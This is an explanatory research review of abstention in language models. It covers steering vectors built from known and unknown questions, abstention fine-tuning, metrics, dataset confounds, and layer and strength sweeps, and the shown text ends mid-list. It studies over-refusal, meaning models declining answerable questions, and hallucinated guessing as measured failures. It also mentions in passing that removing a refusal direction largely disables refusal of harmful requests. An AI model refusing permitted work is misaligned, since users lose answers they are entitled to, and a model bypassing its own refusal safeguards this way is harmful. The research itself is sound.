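# Abstention steering vectors and abstention fine-tuning on unfamiliar domains

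## Abstention, unfamiliar questions and how transfer is measured

A large language model abstains when it declines to answer, most simply by saying "I don't know", because it lacks the knowledge or information that the question requires. Without training to abstain, models tend to do so too rarely. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute part of this problem to reinforcement learning that rewards only success, since a long-shot guess might earn a reward and admitting ignorance never does.

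Researchers can make a model abstain more often by adding a vector to its internal activations while it runs, or by fine-tuning it on examples of declining to answer. Either method can do well on questions like those used to build it, but it is less clear which keeps working on questions from another dataset or subject, or in another format.

A question is known to a model if the model answers it correctly in most samples, and unknown if the model gets it wrong in most samples. For example, a model asked ten times who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* might name Jane Austen every time. Asked ten times who was mayor of a small Bavarian town in 1911, it might give seven different names, all wrong. The first question is known to this model and the second is unknown. Ideally, the model would answer the first and abstain on the second.

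Whether the mayor question counts as unknown depends on who is asked. The town's archivist could answer it, and a bigger model might too. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, the most accurate model (Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1) scores 68%. Because models differ in what they know, researchers often label questions by sampling the model itself. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) draw 256 responses per question for one of the methods they test, and mark a question as beyond the model's knowledge only if all 256 are wrong. That is much stricter than "wrong in most samples". A question that the model gets right once in fifty tries would probably be marked as beyond its knowledge under the looser rule but not under theirs.

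### Reasons to abstain

Missing knowledge is one of several reasons a model may abstain, and experiments often mix them. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) follows an earlier survey in sorting the reasons into limits of the model's knowledge, ambiguity in the query, and conflict with human values. The last category covers refusing harmful requests, which is a different behaviour and matters here only where an experiment studies it alongside missing knowledge.

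Itai and colleagues create pairs of knowledge questions by replacing the name in a real question with a fictional one. For example, they pair "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" with a question about *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist. No model can know the author, so the question can be labelled without sampling any answers. However, a made-up name may be odd in ways that the name of an obscure real mayor is not. A method built on such pairs could respond to odd names and miss cases where a model doesn't know about something real.

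In passage-based questions, the model has to answer from a supplied document that doesn't contain the answer. If the task allows only the document as evidence, the model should decline even when it has the fact stored in its weights.

An ambiguous question has more than one correct answer. For example, "When did the film Casino Royale come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that title, and adding "2006" identifies which one is meant. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) distinguishes ambiguous questions from those whose meaning is clear but which omit necessary information, such as an algebra problem that asks for x² + y without defining y.

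### The two methods

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a long list of numbers for each one, called activations, which change with every input. The list passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. The weights are the numbers that determine what each layer computes, and they change only in training. Qwen3-4B, the small open-weight model that Itai and colleagues mainly study, has 36 layers and 2,560 numbers per token.

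Run-time steering changes a model's activations without changing its weights. Researchers first find an abstention vector r, a direction in activation space, by contrasting unknown with known (or unanswerable with answerable) questions. As the model generates its reply, they add the vector to the activation x at a chosen layer, giving x + m·r, where m is the steering strength. A positive m should increase abstention, and a negative m should reduce it. The size of the change also depends on the length of r, which is one if the vector is normalized but can vary if it is the raw difference between two averages, so a strength of 16 in one paper may produce a smaller change than a strength of 2 in another.

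Abstention fine-tuning changes the model's weights so that it declines unknown questions and answers known ones without intervention at inference. The supervised form, refusal-aware instruction tuning, trains on known questions paired with their answers and unknown questions paired with "I don't know". Other forms train on preferences between replies, or use reinforcement learning that rewards abstaining less than a right answer but more than a wrong one.

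### Counting refusals

Four measures describe the result of either method.

- Abstention recall is the share of questions that should be declined on which the model abstains.
- The over-refusal rate is the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains.
- The hallucination rate on unknown questions is the share of them that the model answers wrongly.
- Accuracy on known questions is the share of them that the model answers correctly, with refusals counted as failures.

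Some papers compute accuracy only over the questions the model answered. That figure can rise just because the model abstains on harder questions. Liang and colleagues report accuracy over both the answered questions and the full set.

Suppose two methods, A and B, are each tested on 100 known and 100 unknown questions, and every answer to an unknown question is wrong. The last column shows the results for a version of method A that tosses a coin for each question A would answer and refuses if it lands heads.

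| | Method A | Method B | Method A plus coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstentions on unknown questions | 70 | 80 | 85 |
| Wrong answers on unknown questions | 30 | 20 | 15 |
| Abstentions on known questions | 10 | 55 | 55 |
| Correct answers on known questions | 86 | 43 | 43 |

Method B is worse than method A at telling known questions from unknown ones, although it looks better when only unknown questions are considered. It refuses 135 times, against 80 for method A, and has higher recall and a lower hallucination rate. But if method A also refused some of its remaining questions at random, it could match method B's over-refusal rate and number of correct answers while hallucinating less, so there is no reason to pick method B, however much a user wants to avoid wrong answers.

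In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on a mix of answerable maths problems and unanswerable ones with abstaining replies, then applied reinforcement learning on maths. The resulting model scored higher than their own method on F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of abstentions that were warranted), but its accuracy on answerable questions was 15.9 points lower under a prompt that invited abstention and 8.5 points lower under an ordinary prompt. A high F1 therefore doesn't rule out over-refusal. F1 also depends on how many unanswerable questions a test contains.

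Models differ widely in how often they abstain without any intervention. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), eight recent models abstained on 0% to 63% of multiple-choice questions that included the correct answer. Replacing that answer with a wrong one raised the rates by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points. The model at 63% would rank first on recall, mostly because it abstains so often even when the correct answer is listed.

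### Four kinds of shift

The source domain is the data researchers use to build the vector or train the model, and to choose its settings. Papers that discuss generalization differ considerably in how far their test data is from the source domain.

The mildest shift is to new questions from the same dataset. Itai and colleagues build each vector from 64 pairs of questions and test it on 128 other pairs made the same way. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, report that fine-tuning raised abstention performance by 14.7% on average, but they also took their training and test questions from the same two benchmarks. Such a test rules out memorized questions as the explanation for a result, but little else, and does not count as a test on a held-out domain.

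A new dataset may keep the same task but differ in the style and selection of its questions, as two collections of short trivia questions can. A new subject or entity type is a larger change, such as moving from films to chemistry or from people to cities.

The remaining shift is to a new question format (open answer, multiple choice or passage-based), which can by itself change how often a model abstains. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark in which models answer with the help of retrieved passages, opens each question with a short scenario about a player. Removing the scenario raised correct abstentions across ten models from 50.9% to 57.4%, while the models attempted answerable questions about as often as before. In multiple choice, a listed "I don't know" option turns abstaining into picking a letter. Liang and colleagues remove that option from one benchmark because, they argue, it makes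 every question formally answerable. The wording of the prompt can also affect results. A 4-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues trained to abstain by reinforcement learning had an F1 of 74.9 when the prompt invited abstention and 62.3 when it did not.

Many experiments change several of these things together. Li and colleagues also test maths-trained models on retrieved passages that contradict one another. The dataset, subject and format all change at once, so a drop in performance could come from any of them.

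### What a matched comparison needs

A fair comparison of steering and fine-tuning applies both to the same base model, because the ranking of methods can change with the model. Pan and colleagues compare five training methods on FreshQA, a set of questions about facts that change over time. R-Tuning, a supervised form of abstention fine-tuning, has the lowest F1 of the five on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but the highest on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, though only by 0.1 points. Steering and fine-tuning should also use the same labels for known and unknown questions, which researchers should take from the base model before altering it.

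Settings have to be chosen using only the source domain. For steering, these are chiefly the layer and the strength. For fine-tuning, they are the learning rate, the length of training and the mix of examples. Someone who tries thirty layers on the held-out questions and reports the best result has used those questions to build the method. When Itai and colleagues vary the strength, they use the layer with the largest effect on the test pairs. That is reasonable for showing that a direction has an effect, but it would be too generous a test of transfer.

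Both methods must be tested on the same held-out questions and scored by the same judge, usually another language model that decides whether a reply abstains and whether an answer is right. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) reports the agreement between two judges on four datasets. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, ranged from 0.83 on science questions to 0.96 on trivia. A change of judge could therefore look like a small transfer effect, especially on datasets where the judges agree less. In one test, Arora and colleagues detect abstentions by matching an exact phrase for their own model but use a language-model judge for the comparison model, so the two sets of scores are hard to compare.

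Finally, methods should be compared at equal over-refusal, for the reason the coin toss illustrates. This is easy with steering, because researchers can vary the strength and record recall at each over-refusal rate. A fine-tuned model usually gives a single point, although Arora and colleagues get several from one model by training it with five levels of caution, each set by a sentence in the prompt. Comparing at equal over-refusal conflicts somewhat with the rule about settings, because a strength that produces 5% over-refusal on the source domain may produce 20% elsewhere. It is therefore sensible to report both the result at the source-domain setting and the full curve of recall against over-refusal.

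### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test in common use. Its more than 35,000 questions come from 20 datasets and include answerable ones so that researchers can detect over-refusal. It covers six reasons for abstaining: an answer that nobody knows, a false premise, outdated information, a subjective matter, missing context and unclear intent. The team created three of the datasets by deleting everything before the final question in standard maths and science problems. A small Llama model judges whether a response abstains, and it was correct on 88% of a hand-labelled sample.

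The original results covered 20 models from the generation of GPT-4o and o1. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one dataset to nearly zero on another. Increasing model size from 8 to 405 billion parameters within the Llama family hardly changed average recall. Two models with extra training for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from.

Later results look better in places but are still uneven. Pan and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 on one dataset for each of the six reasons. F1 was between 84 and 94 on questions nobody can answer, but on FreshQA it was 75.2 for Claude, 48.8 for GPT-5.2 and 32.8 for Gemini. Li and colleagues tested open models from 3 to 32 billion parameters under several kinds of training. When the prompt didn't invite abstention, recall in their main results ranged from 31% to 54% and precision from 84%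 to 93%, and size made little difference above 4 billion parameters. They attribute the small effect of size partly to wrong labels in the benchmark. Tsvilodub and colleagues, drawing on AbstentionBench and a second benchmark, find that reasoning models still abstain less well than people or their ordinary instruction-tuned versions. None of these studies covers the current frontier models, but these would be fairly easy to add with Inspect Evals' *AbstentionBench*, a public reimplementation with the same default judge.

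Arora and colleagues point out that AbstentionBench labels questions only as answerable or unanswerable, with no category for questions that have an answer the tested model cannot reach, such as very hard maths problems. A model that sensibly declines one of these is penalized for over-refusal. High scores are therefore evidence that a model notices defective or unanswerable questions, but much weaker evidence that it recognizes the limits of its own knowledge. Testing whether it recognizes those limits requires factual questions with labels based on the model's own answers.

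## How an abstention vector is built from known and unknown questions

Researchers adapted the usual method for building an abstention vector from work on harmful requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) takes a chat model's average activation on harmful instructions and subtracts its average on harmless ones. Adding the resulting vector makes the model refuse harmless instructions, and removing that direction from the activations largely stops it from refusing harmful ones. For abstention, researchers replace the harmful instructions with unknown questions and the harmless ones with known questions.

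### The procedure

1. Collect questions and label each one as unknown (group U) or known (group K).
2. Run the model on each prompt and, before it writes anything, record the activation at the last prompt token in every layer.
3. Average the activations in each group, separately for each layer.
4. Subtract the known average from the unknown average.
5. Optionally, divide the result by its length.
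6. Add the vector at a chosen layer during generation, scaled by the steering strength.

Write x(q) for the activation that question q produces at one layer, and |U| and |K| for the number of questions in each group. Steps 3 to 6 are then:

a_U = (1/|U|) · Σ x(q), summed over the questions in U

a_K = (1/|K|) · Σ x(q), summed over the questions in K

r = a_U − a_K

r̂ = r / ‖r‖

x′ = x + m·r̂

Here ‖r‖ is the length of r, and r̂ is the normalized vector. Researchers call r a difference-in-means vector. If the questions come in pairs, averaging the differences within pairs gives the same r, so pairing matters only because it controls which questions go in each group.

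The last prompt token is a natural place to measure activations. Each token's activation can draw only on the prompt up to that point, so only the last one reflects the whole prompt. The model also computes the first word of its reply from that activation. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, adds that activations recorded during the reply would mix the model's knowledge with the answer it has already begun to generate.

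Papers differ in which tokens they use to build the vector and where they add it. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, average over all the prompt tokens instead of using only the last one, and add their vector at every token the model generates. Kazei adds a vector only once, at the last prompt token.

### A toy example

Suppose a model's activation at each token is just three numbers. The first is 4 if the model lacks the fact a question asks for and 1 otherwise. The second is 6 for chemistry questions and 2 for film questions. The third is 7 for any English text. Real activations don't keep each feature in its own number, but the arithmetic is the same.

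| Question | Activation |
|---|---|
| Film, known | (1, 2, 7) |
| Film, unknown | (4, 2, 7) |
| Chemistry, known | (1, 6, 7) |
| Chemistry, unknown | (4, 6, 7) |

If half the questions in each group are about film and half are about chemistry, the unknown questions average (4, 4, 7) and the known questions average (1, 4, 7). Subtracting the known average from the unknown average gives (3, 0, 0), because the two groups have the same averages for subject and language. Adding the normalized vector, (1, 0, 0), changes only the first number, which tracks missing knowledge.

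Now suppose the known questions are all about films and the unknown ones are all about chemistry. The difference is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, so the normalized vector is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Adding it at strength 5 to a known film question gives (4, 6, 7), the activation of an unknown chemistry question. The model might well abstain, but more than half of the added vector changes the subject. The balanced vector moves the first number just as far at strength 3. Comparing normalized vectors at equal strength therefore favours the one with less irrelevant content.

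The unbalanced vector is even worse as a detector. A question's score measures how far its activation points along the vector, and is calculated by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results. Known film questions score 2.2 and unknown chemistry questions score 7.2, so the vector perfectly separates the data it was built from. But an unknown film question scores 4.0 and a known chemistry question scores 5.4, when the unknown question should score higher. Someone using the vector to decide when to abstain would discover this only by testing it on other data.

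### How irrelevant differences get in

If features of a question have additive effects on the activation, a feature that shifts the activation by a vector d contributes (p_U − p_K)·d to the difference in means, where p_U and p_K are the shares of unknown and known questions that have the feature. In the unbalanced example, the feature is that the question is about chemistry, p_U is 1, p_K is 0, and d is (0, 4, 0).

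When the two groups come from different sources, p_U − p_K is close to 1 for every feature that distinguishes the sources, and collecting more questions from the same sources doesn't reduce this difference. Small samples also add some imbalance by chance. If half of all questions have a feature and each group contains 64 questions, the two shares will typically differ by about 9 percentage points.

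A vector built from a single subject can also pick up features specific to that subject. The films that a model knows little about may be mostly old or foreign, so "old or foreign film" becomes part of the vector. If film were one of ten subjects, that component would have about a tenth of the weight, while anything common to missing knowledge in all ten would keep its full weight. Testing on new questions from the same source would not reveal the problem, because they have the same imbalance.

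Xenos and colleagues deliberately introduced such a leak. They built steering vectors for ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, first with a natural mix of topics and then with about 90% of the examples from one of five topic groups. They scored the steered text from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The skewed data lowered the score from 0.565 to 0.306. The cosine between the vector and the topic direction, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, reached 0.849. Removing the topic component from the vector raised the score to 0.583, which is good evidence that the topic caused the damage. However, the concepts were unrelated to abstention, and these figures come from a variant that subtracts the average over all the concepts instead of the average of one contrasting group.

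Differences in wording and dataset source are a particular problem for abstention data. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, examine SelfAware and KUQ, two datasets that contain both answerable questions and questions nobody can answer. In both, the answerable questions come from existing trivia-style collections, while the unanswerable ones were written separately. A classifier that sees only which words a question contains, without access to a language model, separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.94 on each dataset. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unanswerable question scores higher than a randomly chosen answerable one, so 0.5 is guessing.) When trained on one dataset and tested on the other, the classifier still reaches 0.89 to 0.91. Good transfer between SelfAware and KUQ is therefore weak evidence that a method has found anything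 about knowledge, because a classifier that uses only words also transfers well.

The same classifier fails on two datasets of closely matched pairs, scoring 0.24 on maths problems and 0.48 on passage-based questions. Classifiers trained on the models' activations do far better on those pairs, so activations carry information about answerability beyond the wording. Even on SelfAware, AUROC stays between 0.81 and 0.92 when Kamiński and colleagues remove the part of the activations that the words predict. A plain difference in means includes both that part and the part the words don't predict.

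Balancing the data helps but may not be enough. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) builds vectors from multiple-choice questions where the desired answer is A as often as B. On some datasets, the vector's effect still depends heavily on whether the desired answer is A or B.

### Template pairs against separately sourced questions

Itai and colleagues test how much the choice of questions matters by keeping the rest of the method fixed. The two questions in each of their template pairs differ only in whether the name is real or fictional, so everything in the shared template cancels. The questions come from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, and the fictional names come from FictionalQA, a dataset about invented worlds. Kimi-K3, a large language model, replaces each real name with a fictional one of the same type, then checks that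 the new name doesn't belong to anything well known and that the two questions are otherwise the same. They aimed for 1,000 pairs and kept 767.

The comparison vector uses the same two datasets without the templates, taking unknown questions from FictionalQA and known questions from Natural Questions, so the two groups also differ in topic and phrasing. Itai and colleagues build both vectors from the same number of pairs, normalize them, and test them on the same separate set of template pairs, with three replies per question.

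On Qwen3-4B, the template vector changed abstention more than the comparison vector did, whether it was added or subtracted, and whether or not the model reasoned before answering. The same was true for ambiguous questions and harmful requests, each with its own vectors. Random vectors of the same length had no clear effect. On the second model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the raw difference vectors were about a tenth as long as on Qwen3-4B, so the steering strengths were smaller. The effect again grew with the strength.

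In one example, Qwen3-4B was asked when a baseball team called the Eco Tough-Guys last had a no-hitter, and it correctly replied that it knew of no such team. With the template vector subtracted, the model placed the team in a real league and gave a date in June 2023.

Some of the template vector's advantage may come from the test questions, which are themselves template pairs and so match the data used to build that vector but not the data used to build the other. A larger effect is also not always better, since adding the vector made the model refuse more of the answerable questions too. The result still supports the view that matched pairs put more of the vector's length into the difference between real and fictional names. It is unknown whether that helps on other kinds of question, which Itai and colleagues say they did not test.

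In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) also use matched prompts, with 213 sets across 20 topic categories. Each set pairs a request about something fictional or unsupported with a minimally edited version that has an answer. They fine-tuned a Llama model and a Gemma model to refuse. Adding their knowledge vector to the answerable versions generally increased refusals, strongly in the Llama model and only slightly in the Gemma model.

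However, they kept a set only if all six of their models refused the unanswerable request and answered the edited one. The groups therefore differ in whether the model is about to refuse, as well as in whether it lacks the information. A vector like this could work well for controlling refusal, even if we learn little from it about how the model represents what it doesn't know.

### Invented names or the model's own failures

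Researchers can use real questions instead of inventing names, and label as unknown the ones the model gets wrong. To build fine-tuning data, *R-Tuning* (2023) compares the model's answer to each question with the reference answer and puts the questions that don't match in the uncertain set. Researchers could use the same labels to build a vector. Sampling several answers to each question makes the labels less noisy.

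A vector built from invented names could encode at least three things:

- The model has no memory of this name.
- The name sounds made up.
- The question presupposes something false.

Only the first would clearly help with the obscure Bavarian mayor. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) includes questions that could help separate these possibilities. They cover invented countries such as Karvistan, which can be recognized as fake from the name alone; real but obscure cases such as the capital of Nauru; and real places that might sound invented, such as Vanuatu. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of Polish language models, puts famous, obscure and fabricated names into the same question template, with 42 of each for athletes, cities, writers and musicians. A vector built from the famous and fabricated names could be tested on the obscure ones. If it responded much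 more strongly to fabricated names than to obscure ones, it would be tracking more than unfamiliarity.

Labels based on the model's own failures avoid the odd names and more closely match the behaviour users care about. But a model fails more often on obscure subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorts subjects into three levels of popularity and finds that correct recall accounts for 5% of cases at the lowest level and 52% at the highest. Splitting questions into known and unknown therefore also largely separates famous subjects from obscure ones. The two splits differ when a model is wrong about a famous subject, an error that the subject's popularity wouldn't predict. One type of hallucination rises from 1% of cases at the lowest level to 14% at the highest.

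Subject matter can affect the vector in the same way. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) gives the example of a model that does poorly on history but can answer questions about Abraham Lincoln. A predictor trained on that model's errors may just learn to recognize history questions, and would then mistakenly predict errors on the questions about Lincoln. A difference in means has the same weakness, because history questions would be over-represented in the unknown group.

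The questions a model gets wrong can also share the same correct answer. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) asked a small Llama model whether one statement followed from another or contradicted it. The model answered "follows" for all 4,957 contradictions. They built a vector from the difference between its successes and failures, then applied it to questions where the statement did follow. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4% because the vector pushed the model towards answering "contradiction" whatever the question. The task tested logic rather than abstention, but an abstention vector built from true-or-false questions could have the same problem if the model nearly always answers "true".

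Researchers can choose known and unknown questions that share a template, such as "Who directed this film?", and can balance the subjects and correct answers across the two sets. Popularity is harder to match because it is closely tied to what the model learned. Matching for it leaves only famous subjects that the model gets wrong and obscure ones that it gets right, and these may be few and unusual.

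### Refusals against wrong answers

Kazei uses a third contrast, between questions that a model refuses and questions that it answers wrongly. The model lacks the correct answer in both groups, so the resulting direction should reflect the decision to refuse more than the lack of knowledge. On a benchmark of 784 factual questions, Qwen3-1.7B refused 147 and answered 402 wrongly. All 147 refused questions concerned events after the model's training data ended, compared with 246 of the 402 answered wrongly.

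Kazei computed the plain difference in means at the last layer and compared it with the direction found by a linear probe, a classifier trained to tell the two groups apart from their activations. The cosine between the two directions was only 0.46, although chance would give about 0.02. Passing a direction through the model's output layer shows which words it makes more likely. The probe direction made "As" more likely, which is the usual first word of this model's refusals ("As of my knowledge cutoff..."). The difference in means did too, but it also promoted words such as "current", "currently" and "present". Those words dominated when Kazei compared only questions about events after the cutoff, so the uneven share of older questions can't fully explain them.

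About 96% of the length of the difference-in-means vector lay in the two directions along which the activations varied most, compared with 47% for the probe. The difference in means joins the centres of the known and unknown questions, so it includes any large variation that happens to differ between the two groups. A probe gives less weight to directions in which questions of the same group vary widely.

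Kazei concludes that the plain difference picks up topical and temporal content. But this model may refuse partly because a question sounds recent, in which case the temporal content is part of what causes the refusals. Either way, a vector that depends on recency would be of little use for a question about 1911.

However, a probe isn't automatically the better steering vector. Kazei trained the same kind of probe on activations from just before the model's final normalization step, and it separated the groups about as well as the original (88.9% against 89.4%). But adding its direction changed the first word to a refusal opening in only 41% of wrong answers, against 92% for the original.

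Steering this model with labels based on right and wrong answers worked much less well. Kazei trained another probe to separate correct answers from everything else and steered the model along that direction. Between 0% and 17% of replies became refusals, with no consistent relation to steering strength. The probe was also only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier that used only features of the question, including its subject and expected difficulty. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, a similar comparison gave a margin of 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 24.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B. Models may therefore differ greatly in how much a vector built from their own failures reveals about their knowledge, beyond what can be predicted from the question.

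## How the choice of layer and strength changes refusals

The same abstention vector can leave a model's replies unchanged, make the model abstain or turn its text into nonsense, depending on which layer researchers add it to and how strongly they add it.

### Early, middle and late layers

Adding a steering vector at an early layer can disrupt almost all of the model's computation, including the processing of the question's meaning. Activations also tend to get longer with depth, so a vector of fixed length is larger relative to the activations in early layers.

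By the middle layers, the model's activations usually encode what the question is about but don't yet determine the wording of the reply. Adding a vector there can affect whether the model answers, and the remaining layers can still produce fluent text.

Activations in the last layers are close to the model's output, so a vector from there may mostly encode the first word of a refusal. For example, the last-layer direction in Kazei's experiments made "As" more likely. Itai and colleagues leave out the last layer, and note that the earlier work on harmful requests excluded late layers to avoid this problem. Son and colleagues find that refusals from ignorance and refusals of harmful requests share a dominant direction, and that the features specific to each kind emerge sharply in the final layers. A late vector may therefore contain more information about how to phrase a particular kind of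 refusal.

How much this matters depends on the question format. On open questions, if a vector only pushes the model to begin with "As", the model could still finish the sentence with an invented answer. In multiple choice, the whole reply can be a single number, so pushing the model towards the number for "I don't know" is enough. A late-layer vector could therefore score very well on multiple choice but fail on open questions.

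### A sweep over layers and strengths

To study missing knowledge, Itai and colleagues added their normalized template vector to Qwen3-4B at every layer except the last, with strengths of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and also subtracted it at the same strengths. This gave about 350 settings for each vector. All their experiments, including the judging of replies and the runs on a second model, took about 1,310 hours of GPU time, which probably explains why most papers try far fewer settings.

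Steering in the early layers often made the text collapse, for example into endless repetition of one token. The team flagged any setting where more than 10% of replies collapsed, and excluded the early layers from their analysis because they had flagged so many settings there. Steering affected abstention most in the middle layers. The effect was largest at layer 19 for missing knowledge, layer 20 for ambiguous questions and layer 17 for harmful requests.

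The effects generally grew with strength, but at strength 32, more than 10% of replies collapsed at some layers. Itai and colleagues focus on 16, which changed abstention the most with little collapse. They chose both the strength and the layer using results on their test questions. The results hardly depended on whether the model reasoned before answering. At strength 16, the correlation between the two modes across layers averaged 0.94 for abstention on questions the model should decline and 0.93 on answerable ones.

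The separation between the two groups of questions is only a rough guide to which layer to steer, though using it to choose the layer would take much less compute than the sweep. Itai and colleagues measured separation with the Fisher discriminant ratio, which compares the distance between the groups' averages with the spread inside each group. For missing knowledge, the ratio peaked at layer 23, four layers after the one where steering worked best. For ambiguous questions, steering worked in the middle layers even though the ratio did not rise noticeably there.

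A vector does not necessarily work at every layer where a classifier can detect the relevant feature. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to detect ambiguous questions from the activations of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy levelled off before layer 5 in all three. But in the experiments on Qwen3-4B, adding a vector in the early layers often produced broken text.

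The best layer also varies between models. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) searched for the best layer for each of seven behaviours, including refusal and hallucination. The best layers Raj found were 11 to 16 in three models with 32 layers, and 17 to 19 in Qwen2.5 7B, which has only 28. Layer 13, copied from a paper on Llama, would therefore be too early to add the vector in Qwen2.5.

### Why strengths need a unit

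When researchers add a vector v at strength m, the change has length |m|·‖v‖. Raj divides this by the typical length of an activation at the same layer, ‖x‖, to get a relative strength:

η = |m| · ‖v‖ / ‖x‖

A higher strength can change activations less if the steering vector is shorter. Suppose activations typically have length 400. A strength of 2 changes them by 50% of that length if the vector has length 100, but by only 5% if it has length 10. A strength of 16 changes them by 4% if the vector is normalized to length 1.

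Itai and colleagues tried strengths from 0.25 to 8 on the Llama model, instead of 2 to 32, because their raw vectors were much shorter in that model. With a normalized vector, a strength of 8 adds about 80% of the raw difference in the Llama model, where its length is around 10, but only about 8% in Qwen3-4B, where its length is around 100.

Two other sweeps use different units again. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) steers a model's confidence and measures how often it abstains. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) steers 50 behaviours, but none of them is abstaining because the model doesn't know the answer.

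| Study | Model | What a strength of 1 adds | Strengths tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itai and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | A vector of length 1 | 2 to 32 |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | 3% of the typical activation length at that layer | 0.5 to 2 |
| Bas and Novak | Llama 3.1 8B | The raw difference in means | 1 to 20 |
| Raj | Four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters | The average length of seven behaviour vectors at that layer | 0.5 to 2 |

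Even when strength is measured in relative terms, two experiments aren't fully comparable if one adds the vector at every token of the reply, as Raj does, and the other adds it only once. One workaround is to increase each vector's strength until the model refuses almost everything, then compare the full curves of refusal against strength. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) steers along 11 refusal directions, at strengths that produce anything from weak to nearly saturated refusal.

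### Steering confidence in Gemma 3 27B

Kumaran and colleagues turned SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, into a multiple-choice test. Each question had one correct option, three wrong ones and a fifth for abstaining. One question asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. In the prompt, they warned the model that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did.

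They built their vector from differences in confidence, using only questions the model had answered correctly. For each question, they subtracted the probability of abstaining from the calibrated probability of the model's best answer. They chose 25 questions from the 75 with the largest margins and 25 from the 75 with the smallest. The model's average confidence was 64% in the first group and 29% in the second. They also balanced how often the model had chosen each option number, so that the vector would not include a preference for, say, option 3.

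Subtracting the low-margin group's average activation from the high-margin group's gives a vector that should make the model more confident. Reversing it should make the model abstain more. The model was right on all 50 questions, so the contrast can't simply be between right and wrong answers. But the probability of abstaining was 12% in the high-margin group and 27% in the low-margin group, so the vector may partly encode how close the model was to choosing the fifth option.

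The team tested the vector on 500 other questions from the same dataset. Without steering, the model abstained on about 28% of them. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the strongest push towards low confidence raised abstention to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. The effect peaked at layer 31, which the team calls an intermediate layer. The strongest push was only 6% as long as a typical activation, so a small change at the right layer can have a large effect.

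However, the vector controlled how often the model abstained much better than it controlled which questions the model abstained on. The table shows results at the two extremes as shares of all questions, calculated from the reported abstention rates and accuracies.

| | Strongest push to high confidence | Strongest push to low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 7% | 66.5% |
| Answered correctly | 50% | 20% |
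| Answered wrongly | 43% | 14% |

From the first column to the second, correct answers fell by about 30 percentage points and wrong answers by about 29. Accuracy on the questions the model still answered rose from 53.7% to 59.2%. Refusing at random would have left it unchanged, so the vector was only somewhat better than chance at withholding wrong answers rather than correct ones.

Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the steering effect to a shift of probability between the abstention option and the real answers. This is weak evidence that the vector changes an internal sense of confidence, because the model chooses the most probable option, and any vector that directly made abstention more likely would produce a similar shift. The steering effect peaks at an intermediate layer, which is better evidence that the vector acts on something earlier than the choice of output. Each reply was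 a single number, so the experiment can't show whether steering damages the model's writing.

### Too much strength

Bas and Novak measured how written replies change as the steering strength increases. The 50 behaviours they tested included personality traits, sycophancy, talking like a pirate and imitating Marie Curie. They added each vector at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, and GPT-4.1 scored the replies for coherence, relevance to the question and how well they expressed the behaviour.

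As steering strength increased, expression of the behaviour rose, peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell. Coherence and relevance declined steadily and approached zero at large strengths. This probably contributed to the fall in expression, since a model that can't write a coherent sentence can't convincingly play a character. The peak strength varied by behaviour, and a few formatting habits benefited from stronger steering. For a vegan persona, vectors built from more examples worked at higher strengths.

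The abstention curve could look different depending on the judge. A garbled reply contains no answer, so a judge that doesn't check for coherence might count it as an abstention. The measured abstention rate would then keep rising after the replies had become useless. Itai and colleagues used a judge that checked only for abstention, so their separate count of collapsed replies is important.

Steering can also damage a model before its text visibly falls apart. Raj studied this with contrastive activation addition, a difference-in-means method that uses paired answers, one of which shows the behaviour and one of which doesn't. The procedure had four steps:

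1. Build a vector for each behaviour at every layer.
2. Choose the layer with the largest effect on validation questions.
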